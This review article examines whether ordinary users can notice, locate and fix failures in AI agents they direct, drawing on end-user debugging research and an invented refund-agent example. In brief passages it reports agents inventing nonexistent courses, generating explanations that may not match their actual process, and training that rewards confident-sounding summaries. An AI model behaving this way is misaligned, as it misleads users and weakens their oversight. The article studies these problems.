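# Can Ordinary Users Find and Diagnose Failures in the AI Agents They Direct?

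## Agents, end users and the parts of debugging

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or email. A person directs it in ordinary language, with requests such as "find me a flight" or "sort this inbox". Many of the people who now do this have never written code, and they are often the only ones who can see that a result is wrong. They may not notice the error, or may not be able to work out what happened and fix it. These are problems of debugging, the work of finding and removing errors in a program. For about three decades, researchers have studied how non-programmers debug, mostly with spreadsheets.

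Unlike a chatbot, an agent does more than produce text. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) list four properties and expect an agent to have at least some of them. The person and the system share the initiative, the system acts in an environment, it alternates between reasoning and using tools in a loop, and the person can supervise it, interrupt it and recover from its errors. In the loop, the model reads the request and calls a tool, such as a search of order records. It uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it produces a final answer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent often needs more than 40 such steps to fix a problem in a software project. Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. Shome and colleagues collected 102 products that companies market to the public as agents,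 and they warn that many products with that label may not fully have any of the four properties.

### Instructions as programs

Developers release agents that can do many things but aren't set up for any particular task, so users do that setup themselves. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes several chat platforms that let people save a set of instructions as a "custom agent", often with tools attached, and notes that some run marketplaces where others can get these agents. Some people go much further. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with people who built their own AI companions from general-purpose models by adding external memory, scheduled wake-ups or tools. Six of them had no programming experience when they started.

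Instructing an agent often counts as programming under the definition that Ko, Abraham and colleagues adopt in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*. In their sense, a program is any set of specifications that a computing device can carry out, possibly with different inputs each time. They made the definition broad enough to include setting a video recorder to tape a show at a certain hour, and elsewhere they list email rules among the things people program. A standing instruction to an agent fits because it will apply to messages or orders that do not exist yet. A single request ("find me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday") fits less well, since it runs once on one set of inputs. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, similarly concludes that some prompts, the texts people write to steer a model, are programs.

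End-user programming means making or changing a program's behavior without being a professional programmer, and an end user is a person who uses or customizes a system for their own purposes and does not develop software for a living. Ko and colleagues instead define end-user programming by the program's purpose. Under their definition, a professional developer who writes a throwaway script for herself is doing end-user programming, while an accountant gradually stops doing it as a family-loan spreadsheet becomes the office tax spreadsheet. *Injectra* (2026) still uses that definition. A study that follows it can therefore be about end-user programming even if all its participants are skilled programmers, which matters when interpreting its results.

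People who program for their own ends care more about the grades, invoices or refunds than about quality control, which helps explain how their programs go wrong. They seldom write down what the program should do. Ko and colleagues observe that these requirements can stay implicit, and that the person may not even be aware of them.

There are many end-user programmers. Ko and colleagues cite a 2005 projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work. Many of the 55 million, though not all, would write formulas or queries. That was before anyone could program by describing what they wanted. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) proposed a "generative shift hypothesis", that generative AI would lead to more end-user programming and more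 kinds of it.

### The refund example

In an invented case, a woman who runs a small online raincoat shop gives an agent access to her order records, email and payment account, and tells it to refund orders returned within 30 days. She means 30 days from delivery, but the agent counts from the order date.

A customer orders a coat on 1 March, and it arrives on 12 March. The customer's return reaches the shop on 5 April, 24 days after delivery and 35 days after the order. The agent declines the refund and sends the customer a polite email about the 30-day limit.

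The owner sees a line in the evening summary: nine returns handled, eight refunded, one declined as too late. It doesn't look odd, because customers do send things back late. No tool reported an error, the arithmetic is correct, and the reason given for declining the return is her own rule.

Most of the time the error has no effect. If delivery takes *d* days, her rule and the agent's rule disagree only about returns that come in during the last *d* days of the window. That means the last two days with two-day delivery, and the last 11 for the customer who waited 11 days. Because an order date never falls after a delivery date, the agent will sometimes refuse a refund that is due but will never grant one that isn't, so the shop's bank balance shows no sign of trouble. The refused customer has the best evidence of the error, but may shop somewhere else instead of complaining.

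In debugging, a *failure* is a result or action that differs from what the user wanted, here the declined refund. A *fault* is the part of a program, instruction or agent run that causes the failure, here the step where the agent counted the 30 days from the order date. The agent could do this because the instruction did not specify a start date, and the owner can fix the fault by changing the instruction.

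The *oracle* is whoever or whatever decides whether a result is correct. In this shop the oracle is the owner, because the rule she had in mind isn't written down anywhere. If she reads the line about the late return and accepts it as correct, she makes an *oracle mistake*. Her *mental model* is her picture of how the agent works, which she uses to predict what it will do. It includes the belief that the agent knows what "30 days" means in her shop.

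The *trace* is the record an agent shows of its plan, steps, stated reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in roughly the same sense. In the refund run, one line of the trace would contain the order date and the number 35.

The last term is *silent defect*, an error that produces no warning and passes the checks the user can see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted such defects in programming tasks, using code that passed every visible check but broke some less obvious requirement. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took software projects with detailed task documents and made 500 changes to the code, each of which made it depart from the document. A change counted only if the project's existing tests still passed and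 a new test, written for that one behavior, went from pass to fail. In a separate set of cases, they left the code alone and deleted conditions from the document, which is closer to what the shop owner did. Omitting one rule, on how to score unanswered questions, could reverse a ranking of AI models.

The researchers made these gaps and changes themselves, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong in this way. But a third set came from real coding sessions in which users had objected afterward to a choice the agent had made on its own, so the problem does occur in real use.

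### Four jobs

Debugging involves four jobs for the shop owner. She has to notice that the agent wrongly declined a refund, locate the fault behind it (which researchers call *fault localization*), correct it, and check that the correction broke nothing else. Ko and colleagues count noticing a failure as testing, and use "debugging" only for locating and correcting the errors behind a known failure. For agents, a wider sense that includes noticing is more useful, because the other three jobs don't start until somebody notices the failure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys museum tickets for the wrong day. The user can take over and fix the order, but only after recognizing that the day is wrong.

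Noticing a bug and fixing it are separate abilities, and some of the clearest evidence comes from agents. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests agents on web applications that each have one known bug. Agents fix bugs reliably when they have a bug report, but when they must find the bug themselves, the best agent passes 59.0% of the tasks. The researchers looked closely at four agents on one task, and all four ran into the failure, but only two treated it as a bug. An agent that builds a small application for one person usually has no testing team behind it, so any bug it misses reaches the user.

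Locating the fault also seems to be harder than correcting it. *SkillLens* (2026) reports interviews with five people who write and maintain "skills", reusable instructions for agents. Their main difficulties were deciding which errors deserved attention, understanding those errors from particular cases, and working out how to revise from one run to the next, rather than editing the text. The sample is very small and consisted of students and engineers, but the shop owner's position looks similar. Anyone could type her five-word correction, "counting from the delivery date", but it is harder to find out that the instruction needs it.

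People tend to skip the final check. *Botender* (2025) reports that people without AI expertise often revise a prompt for the one situation they have in mind without considering how the new wording affects other situations. Ko and colleagues report an older version of this habit, in which people change their code until it appears to work, often adding new errors.

Suppose the shop owner adds her five words and the agent now handles the disputed return correctly. But some customers collect their coats in person, and those orders have no delivery date. The agent finds the field empty, treats the return as inside the window, and refunds a coat bought last autumn. This failure is the opposite of the first, and the shop has already paid the refund.

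### How an agent differs from a spreadsheet

The owner could have kept her refund rule in a spreadsheet, with order dates in column B, delivery dates in column C and return dates in column D:

`=IF(D2-B2<=30,"refund","decline")`

This formula contains the same fault, since B2 should be C2. It is just as silent, because the cell shows "decline" without a warning. Silent errors in spreadsheets can be expensive. Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one formula. Silent errors therefore predate agents, although the agent differs from the spreadsheet in other ways.

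The formula returns the same answer every time it is given the same dates, but an agent may not. Huo and colleagues explain that repeated runs on the same input can differ in their tool calls, reasoning and final output, so a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed anything. If the owner runs the disputed return again, the agent might count from delivery this time, and she would conclude that the problem had gone away. The symptom is also a poor guide to the cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that different faults can look alike from outside. A wrongly declined refund could equally come from a misread email or a stale order record.

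Writing the instruction in English also let the owner leave the choice between B and C open without noticing, whereas writing the formula would have forced her to choose. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general weakness of directing agents by prompt, because users struggle to specify the procedure they want, especially for tasks like planning a trip, where the right answer depends on taste. Such tasks also make the oracle's job harder. Whether a refund is due has one right answer, but Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can give several different acceptable answers to the same request, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking.

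A wrong word in a cell does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent sends emails and moves money itself. Shome and colleagues note that errors can compound from step to step and end in actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the owner can apologize and pay it later, but recovering a refund sent by mistake is much harder. Some systems ask for approval before an irreversible action, which helps only if the person can tell at that moment whether the action is right.

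The most fundamental difference is that she can click on the cell and read the whole rule, whereas an agent's behavior comes from a model's numerical weights, which she cannot inspect as she would a formula. The trace is a weak substitute. Huo and colleagues put a long run at over a hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and a wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50. The model also generates the reasons given in the trace, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such explanations may not match the process that produced the behavior. The trace's one advantage is that it is in plain language. A person who could not understand a nested formula can read "35 days since order date" and see the problem at once, provided she gets to that line.

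A spreadsheet user can build a mental model of the system from the formula, but someone directing an agent has to build one by watching what the agent does. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* reports that even developers who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form a reliable mental model.

### Who counts as an ordinary user

The shop owner is an ordinary user who knows her trade, writes no code, and uses an agent to handle returns. Researchers rarely recruit people like her. The 36 people in the main study by Dissanayake and colleagues were between 19 and 35, and all had at least basic Python programming skills. The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm and all familiar with agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews how people read traces and describes one study of four software engineers and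 another of seventeen developers.

Shome and colleagues came closer to studying ordinary users. They recruited 31 people, aged 18 to over 65, through social media and Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They were new to agents, though most of them used chatbots and similar tools frequently. Readers often cannot tell how much a study's participants knew about AI. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveyed 121 user studies of systems that explain themselves, and only 34 reported this.

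Studies with technical participants probably overstate how well ordinary users would do, at least where the work involves code, because success with silent defects rose with programming skill in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. But laboratory studies could also understate how well ordinary users would do, because participants have to learn from a task sheet what the correct result would be. The shop owner has handled refunds for years and would recognize that the date is wrong if she looked at the right line of the trace.

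## Three views of what users can be asked to do

Researchers disagree about whether the shop owner is likely to read that line of the trace, and about whether anyone should depend on her to. One group thinks ordinary users can debug the systems that work for them if the tools suit the way they already work (the *support view*). Another thinks user oversight is mostly nominal and would shift the burden to agent makers and automatic checks (the *nominal-oversight view*). Others would have people report what looks wrong, machines search for the cause, and someone pool the reports of many users (the *division-of-labor view*).

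Proponents of all three views leave people to make some judgments about what is correct, and they borrow each other's remedies. They disagree mainly about what to expect of a user who is busy, untrained and inclined to trust the agent.

### The support view

This view comes largely from Margaret Burnett, Todd Kulesza, Simone Stumpf, Amy Ko and their colleagues. A company can test a spam filter before releasing it, but the filter then learns from one person's mail, and a month later it follows rules that nobody at the company has seen. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) conclude that users are "the only people in a position to debug" assistants that learn this way.

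In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) argue that when an untrained user is the only person who can judge whether a system's output is right, the testing method has to suit her. She will judge only a few cases, perhaps fewer than ten, so the software should pick the ones most likely to be wrong. Mistakes made with high confidence matter most, because she can't spot them from the system's own estimate of its accuracy. The method must also run fast enough to work inside the program she already uses. To explain why people test so little, Groce and colleagues borrow the explanation that skipping a test saves time immediately, while the errors people happen to catch persuade them that they are catching enough.

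Fixing the system by giving it more examples is often too slow. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to put messages from her colleague Bob about hockey in the sports folder, messages about their joint project in the project folder, and the rest in a folder for Bob. She doesn't have enough of Bob's email to teach the program this by example, and the hockey season may be over before she does. But she already knows which words matter. If the program shows her the words it relies on, she can add some and delete others.

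In *explanatory debugging*, the system explains its predictions and the user corrects it by changing the explanation. A project summary from Oregon State University, reproduced on the research grant database Grantome, describes this as a loop. The user notices a misfiled message, with some help from the system, and asks for an explanation. She then replies with a constraint, such as that "today" is not an important word, and immediately sees what changes.

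Ko and colleagues also argue from users' priorities. These users put their own work ahead of quality control, so support for testing and debugging should fit into that work. On this view, if a user misses an error, the tool is the first place to look for the cause.

*Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), which is about teachers who build software by describing it to an AI, argues that some of this carries over to agents because writing code was only part of the difficulty. People who describe a program in ordinary language still have to specify what they want and debug what they get.

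The older systems were much simpler than agents, though. The 2015 prototype sorted messages with naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from individual words, and an agent has no comparable list of words to show the user. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because a program can explain it accurately without overwhelming the user, and they left open whether other models would also be suitable.

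Groce and colleagues argue that what counts as a fault someone can locate depends on what that person can change. The shop owner can rewrite her instruction, so the missing words "from the delivery date" are a fault she can fix. If the model sometimes misreads dates, she can work around the problem or give up on the agent, but no debugging tool will let her repair the model. The support view is therefore strongest for faults in instructions.

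This view is also hard to refute, because its supporters can blame every failure on the tool. Kulesza and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that some users' corrections had made an earlier prototype's predictions worse, and they treated this as a sign of barriers that better design might remove. They may be right, but a fair test of the view needs a tool that its own designers consider good.

### The nominal-oversight view

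Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies and policymakers tell users to review claims, double-check for mistakes and prevent harm. They argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that nearly all of it now falls on users, who have almost no means of doing it.

Overseeing an agent is hard partly because the user must grant permissions, check the agent's choices and foresee what could go wrong, all while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces plans, reasons and tool calls faster than she can read them. Most of its requests for approval are harmless, so she gets used to approving them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (*automation bias*), and to agree more readily with an answer they see before forming their own.

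Mitchell and colleagues also argue that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". They take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its human operator keeps, so the operator is least prepared when finally needed.

Training could make this problem worse. Developers often train models on people's approval, treating it as a sign of quality. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

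The usual answer to such worries is transparency: the agent shows its work, typically as a list of steps and summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue, from three small studies of people checking an agent's results, that this creates "an illusion of accountability". A trace detailed enough to expose an error is too long to read, but a summary can leave the error out. In the raincoat shop, the summary might list three steps: checked the order, applied the 30-day rule, informed the customer. Every step sounds sensible, so the user may assume the result is right.

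Mitchell and colleagues would keep oversight but want developers to decide in advance what an agent may do alone, reserve the user's attention for decisions that need judgment, and use machines to verify the rest. They say organizations that deploy agents should give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, and keep them separate from anyone who gains from approval. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them.

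They reject the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that following explanations takes the same attention that long use of agents wears down, and that no interface can correct a mismatch between a person's abilities and the job. They also reject the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorize.

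The first half of this argument has stronger support than the second. It is plausible that users struggle to keep up with an agent's output, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed this directly. To support the claim that supervising agents erodes people's abilities over time, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on evidence from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbot use, and software developers' own reports. The case for moving the burden could stand without this second claim, because users who don't have time to check an agent's output can miss errors even if they haven't lost any skill.

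Many of the remedies also assume an employer. The shop owner has nobody to rotate with, and she can't separate the reviewer from the person who benefits, because she is both. For someone like her, most of the duty would fall on the developer. But the developer's automatic checks can confirm that no refund exceeds the price of the coat; they can't determine which date she meant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect users' review to remain necessary as models improve, because people's ideas of a correct result are personal and change during the task.

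### The division-of-labor view

If noticing a failure and explaining it are separate abilities, the same person needn't do both. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) argues that everyday users can uncover harmful behavior that organized audits miss, even if they don't know how the system works. They know their own circumstances and use the system in ways its testers didn't think of. On this view, the refused customer can help uncover a failure without ever having seen the agent.

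One view is that machines are better suited than users to finding the cause of a failure. *SelfHeal* (2026) proposes using one agent to write repairs and another to check them, because agents' faults are so hard to trace and reproduce. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to automate finding which agent in a group made the decisive mistake and when, because doing this by hand is so laborious.

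One complaint rarely proves much, since the user may have misunderstood or been unlucky. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that individual reports reveal problems nobody thought to test for, and that pooling them shows which problems come from the system. It contrasts two American reporting systems. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, so the emphasis is on settling individual cases. The vaccine safety system looks for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and has found real ones that way.

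If the refund agent counts the return window from the order date in a thousand shops, each owner might see one odd refusal a month and think little of it. The company behind the agent, with all the reports in one place, would see the same complaint repeatedly and could change how the agent handles return windows.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) give the most specific account of who should do what. They designed a process for auditing shopping assistants in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. They sorted its activities by how much AI takes part. A person reads the assistant's replies and decides what to try next without AI help. An AI suggests test messages, flags possible failures and drafts the report, but the person decides on each. Another AI groups the finished reports on its own, and professional staff judge which findings matter.

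Park and colleagues argue that a machine should help people notice harmful claims, because such a claim can hide in one sentence of an otherwise reasonable reply. They leave people to judge whether the claim is harmful, because that depends on who asked and what that person will do with the answer, and models judge this unreliably. They don't present their scheme as the only possible one, and they found that people often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Human oversight can therefore become nominal even in a process designed to prevent that.

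The view also depends on somebody receiving the reports and acting on them. *WeAudit* (2025) describes tools for users who report and for the professionals who have to respond. Dai and colleagues point out that a company running its own reporting system can fix the product but may ignore what it learns, while an outside body can apply pressure but can't change the product. They knew of no AI reporting system in mainstream use that did everything they propose.

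### Where the views part

All three views depend on whether users recognize a wrong result during ordinary work, when nobody has told them to expect one. If users miss most failures even with well-designed tools, the support view becomes very hard to defend. The nominal-oversight view loses its main premise if users can catch most failures with the traces they have now.

The division-of-labor view can hold even if individual users are much worse at recognizing failures. Suppose each user who encounters a failure has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it. If 200 users encounter it, and each notices independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, with four reports on average. But this calculation assumes that many people encounter the same failure and that they don't all miss it for the same reason. If a defect is silent, everyone's chance of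 noticing it can be close to zero, and a failure caused by one owner's private rule may never happen to anyone else. If most serious failures are of these kinds, pooling reports won't help much.

A second dispute is about tracing the cause of a failure. The support view would be weaker if users with good tools still could not find faults in their own instructions, or if machines found them so well that the user's help added nothing. The division-of-labor view would be weaker if machines often needed the user's help. In the refund run, for example, an automatic search might reach the step that subtracts one date from another and find the arithmetic correct. If many faults lie in what the user meant but never wrote down, she will have to supply that information. The nominal-oversight view would be weaker if users regularly traced faults without much effort or expert help.

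The support view depends on explanations helping people tell right results from wrong ones. If explanations mainly make people more confident, including about wrong results, that would be evidence against explanatory debugging and for the charge that traces give false reassurance. A clear increase in the errors people catch would be evidence for the opposite conclusion. The division-of-labor view depends less on whether explanations help, although somebody still has to judge whether the machine's diagnosis makes sense.

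Averages can hide who benefits. Ko and colleagues list gender and *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that she can succeed at a task, among the things that affect how well people use debugging tools. If the tools mostly help users who are already confident, the support view is true of them but not of ordinary users in general. Similarly, if some groups seldom report problems, their problems will look rare in pooled reports. Remedies that rely on an employer don't reach people who use agents at home or run a business alone. That would count against the nominal-oversight view if developers didn't provide remedies for those people.

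Users' checking may not make agents safe, because a user checks for her own purposes and the person harmed may be somebody else, like the customer who never got her refund. If users debug their own agents well but overlook harm to others, the support view could still be right about usefulness, but it would give no grounds for treating users as safety evaluators. Evidence that users regularly prevent serious harm that developers' checks miss would count against calling their oversight nominal. The division-of-labor view depends on reports arriving in time to prevent harm. A report usually comes after the failure, so pooled reports can't protect anyone from a harm that is rare, irreversible and serious the first time it happens.

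## How users picture the system they direct

The support view assumes that people who understand a system better will also be better at correcting it. If the shop owner knows that her agent fills gaps in an instruction without asking, she has a reason to check which date it used, which she wouldn't have if she believed it would ask her about anything unclear. Researchers have tested this assumption and found a weaker link than one might expect.

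### Where the picture comes from

A mental model can be useful without being complete. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish *functional* models, which cover how to use a system, from *structural* models, which cover how and why it works. Someone with only a functional model can use a computer for years and still not know what to do when it won't turn on.

People who direct an agent learn about it mainly from its results. After eight correct refunds, the shop owner may conclude that the agent understands her rule, even if none of the eight returns came late enough for the choice of date to matter.

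People also base their picture of an agent on what they already know. Someone used to search engines may type a few words and expect a list to choose from, while someone who pictures a human assistant may expect it to ask about anything unclear. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues came to see an agent "as if it were an administrative assistant". This was probably better than treating it as a rigid tool, because the agents could do a lot with a short request. In the raincoat shop, the comparison would mislead, since a human assistant would probably ask when the 30 days begin.

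According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), people are more likely to see a machine as a person when their knowledge of people comes readily to mind, when they want to be able to predict the machine, or when they want company. The paper also argues that users can keep their mental models despite contradictory evidence, so they forgive failures that might otherwise make them reconsider how reliable the tool is.

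Developers encourage the comparison with a person. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that chat interfaces, and training that favors reassuring first-person replies, strengthen the impression of a single mind with stable beliefs and goals. It also describes the opposite mistake of concluding that a language model understands nothing because it only predicts the next word. The shop owner may rely on the agent to know what she meant if she thinks of it as a person. If she thinks it understands nothing, she may blame a wrong refusal on the agent's stupidity and never reread her own instruction.

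Users also have to guess what they're seeing on the screen. Shome and colleagues describe a participant who saw the agent Manus report its progress at length and wondered whether turning the reports off would make it work faster. The guess was reasonable, but he couldn't check it from the interface.

### Measuring a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe several methods. Researchers may interview people or ask them to draw the system, think aloud while using it, explain it to somebody else, or predict what it will do next.

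These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same person's understanding. In an interview, the shop owner might say that her agent "follows the 30-day rule", which sounds right. A researcher could then describe the disputed return and ask what the agent will do. She would predict a refund, which would reveal her mistake. People can also predict correctly for a bad reason, so researchers often ask them to explain their predictions.

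Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. The problem affects a sizable literature, as one of these researchers recently reviewed 88 empirical studies of people's mental models of AI. They also expect agents to make matters harder, because agents are opaque, adapt over time and act across a user's files, applications and the web.

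### Teaching people how a system works

Kulesza and colleagues tested whether teaching people how a system works helps them control it. They built an internet radio service called AuPair, with more than 36,000 songs. A listener started a station by naming an artist and could then correct it by rating songs, saying that one was "too mellow", telling the station to prefer or avoid certain words, or ruling out the 1980s. Sixty-two people aged 18 to 35 completed the study, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science.

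Every participant had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The researchers randomly assigned some participants, 30 of those who finished, to another 15 minutes on how the program worked. This group learned what the program could measure in an audio file, where its descriptive words came from, and how it calculated the similarity between two artists. The program compared artists partly by the words people used about them and gave more weight to distinctive words, so "Merseybeat" would steer a station better than "oldies". Participants then used the radio as they liked until the fifth day. The researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and create three stations.

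On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four possible actions. Participants also said how many options they could rule out. The researchers scored the answers as

*soundness* = Σ (*correctness* × *confidence*)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4. The total can range from −24 to 24. A person who is certain and wrong therefore scores lower than one who is guessing. That suits debugging, because a confident misconception sends people to the wrong control.

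The group given an extra 15 minutes of instruction scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. Several days of use therefore taught the other group little about how the radio worked, but their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the instructed group's 5.3. Instruction didn't seem to discourage people: 22 of the 30 instructed participants ended the study more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32.

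The evidence that a sounder model gave people better control is much weaker. Only the listener can say whether a station plays the right music, so the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. The soundness of a participant's model had little relation to either answer. But participants whose soundness scores rose most were more likely to say that the effort had been worth it (p = 0.041, meaning that a link at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time if none existed). However, improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers to that question, and this was one of nine tests that the researchers reported together.

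It is also unclear whether a better understanding made people's corrections more effective or whether people learned by using the controls more. Kulesza and colleagues reject the second explanation because improvement correlated with use of the controls only in the instructed group (0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). With about 30 people in each group, however, that difference could have arisen by chance (a standard comparison of the two correlations gives p of about 0.13). Improvement scores also favor people who started with a poor understanding, because they had more room to improve.

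### Describing a system and predicting it

In a game, unlike in musical taste, researchers can check whether people's predictions are right. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, showed a program playing a simple war game to 124 university students, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The program had learned to estimate how many points each action would bring by playing 30,000 practice games. At each of 14 moves, its tank had to attack one object on a map that included both enemies and friends.

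Before each move, the students clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack and said why. After the last move, they described how the program made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas, including that the program tried to maximize its score and that it preferred to attack enemies.

After each move, one group of students saw *saliency maps*, which used color to show which parts of the game most affected the program's calculations. A second group saw *reward bars*, which broke down the points the program predicted for each possible attack, with separate bars for, say, damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

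Students who saw both types of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than students who saw neither. Yet at three of the 14 moves, the students who saw both made the worst predictions of any group, and those who saw neither made the best. At one of these moves, a student without explanations correctly expected the tank to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A student who had seen both types tried to combine the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets, and chose the wrong object. The researchers found no evidence that any group's predictions improved as the game went on.

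Explanations also seem to have distracted students from the game. Students who saw only reward bars were less likely than the other groups to mention the current state of the game when justifying a prediction. Some tried to work out what the next bars would look like and then predicted the move that matched. If agents' explanations have a similar effect, the shop owner might study the agent's reasons for refusing a refund and forget to look at the order.

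The program had a flaw that the researchers called "paranoia". During training it sometimes attacked targets at random, including its own side, so it learned to predict penalties for harming friends. The random attacks stopped after training, but the program still predicted these penalties, even for many attacks on enemies. Only eight of the 124 students showed that they understood this. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the bars probably helped, but most students who saw them still missed the flaw.

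That result is discouraging for debugging, because people most need to understand a system when something is wrong with it. The conditions were also generous, since students had up to eight minutes for most moves and the tank had only four possible targets at a time. Even so, the full display contained 24 reward bars, and students who saw the bars found their explanations more mentally demanding than students who saw only the maps did.

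### Writing instructions as if to a person

People can instruct a language model in the same words they would use with a colleague, which causes misunderstandings of its own. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise write instructions for a chatbot. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so the study is now more useful as a record of people's habits than of what chatbots could do.

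According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, participants started with a bot that could list the ingredients and steps of a recipe. They had to make it guide an amateur as a professional chef would, telling jokes, making comparisons, explaining things simply and checking that each step was done. All of them managed to revise their instructions, but they worked opportunistically. They generalized from a single success or failure and treated the bot as if it were human.

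These two habits combine badly. One good joke about onions is weak evidence of how the bot will respond when somebody reports a burned sauce. It might be stronger evidence with a human chef, because a person who can joke about onions usually knows to stop joking when something goes wrong. We know from long experience which abilities tend to go together in people, and it's natural to assume the same of a machine that writes like a person.

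A human listener also fills in what the speaker leaves out, but an agent may not. As a participant in the agent study by Shome and colleagues said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". The missing start date in the refund instruction is an example of such a gap.

*Substance Beats Style*, by Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, compared two explanations for why beginning programming students struggle to get code from language models. They may lack the right technical words, or they may not realize how much information a model needs. What the students told the model mattered more than how they worded it. This is fairly good news for the shop owner, because she doesn't need jargon to say "from the delivery date", though she does need to realize that she has to say it.

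People can learn this to some extent. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, 2026) describes a 45-minute lesson for people with no background in computer science. The lesson probably made them modestly better at telling a model what they wanted. The AuPair tutorial did more in a third of the time, but its subject was much easier: a program with a few controls and a fixed way of comparing artists.

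### What newcomers make of agents

People who direct an agent have to predict its actions as well as its replies. In a study presented at a conference on agentic systems in May 2026, Shome and colleagues asked 31 participants to think aloud while directing two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a 10-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

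The researchers had picked tasks they knew were simple and doable, and participants generally completed them. Average ratings on a standard 100-point usability scale ranged from about 70 for slides made with Operator to about 91 for slides made with Manus. The study identifies five barriers that users met during this mostly successful work, but it wasn't designed to show how often each one makes a task fail.

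One barrier was that people couldn't tell what the agents could do. Some thought they had to hand over a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Others tried to write a perfect first prompt because they feared a vague one would set off a long, useless run. One woman said of Operator, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." It had asked her to take over and sign in to Google Slides, and she thought she was supposed to make the slides herself.

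Another barrier is that agents act as if users already trust them, before users have reason to. A man planning a holiday complained that the agent had never asked whether he wanted one bed or two. Agents also fail to adapt to how different people work and what they know. Someone who asked for a talk about bats got slides with pictures and hardly any text, as though he were an expert who could supply the rest.

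Agents also communicate too much. One participant saw "scrolling down" and "clicking element" in the Manus log and couldn't tell whether these were jargon or signs of a malfunction. The last barrier is that agents often fail to recognize their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites it couldn't control, and Manus recommended courses that didn't exist.

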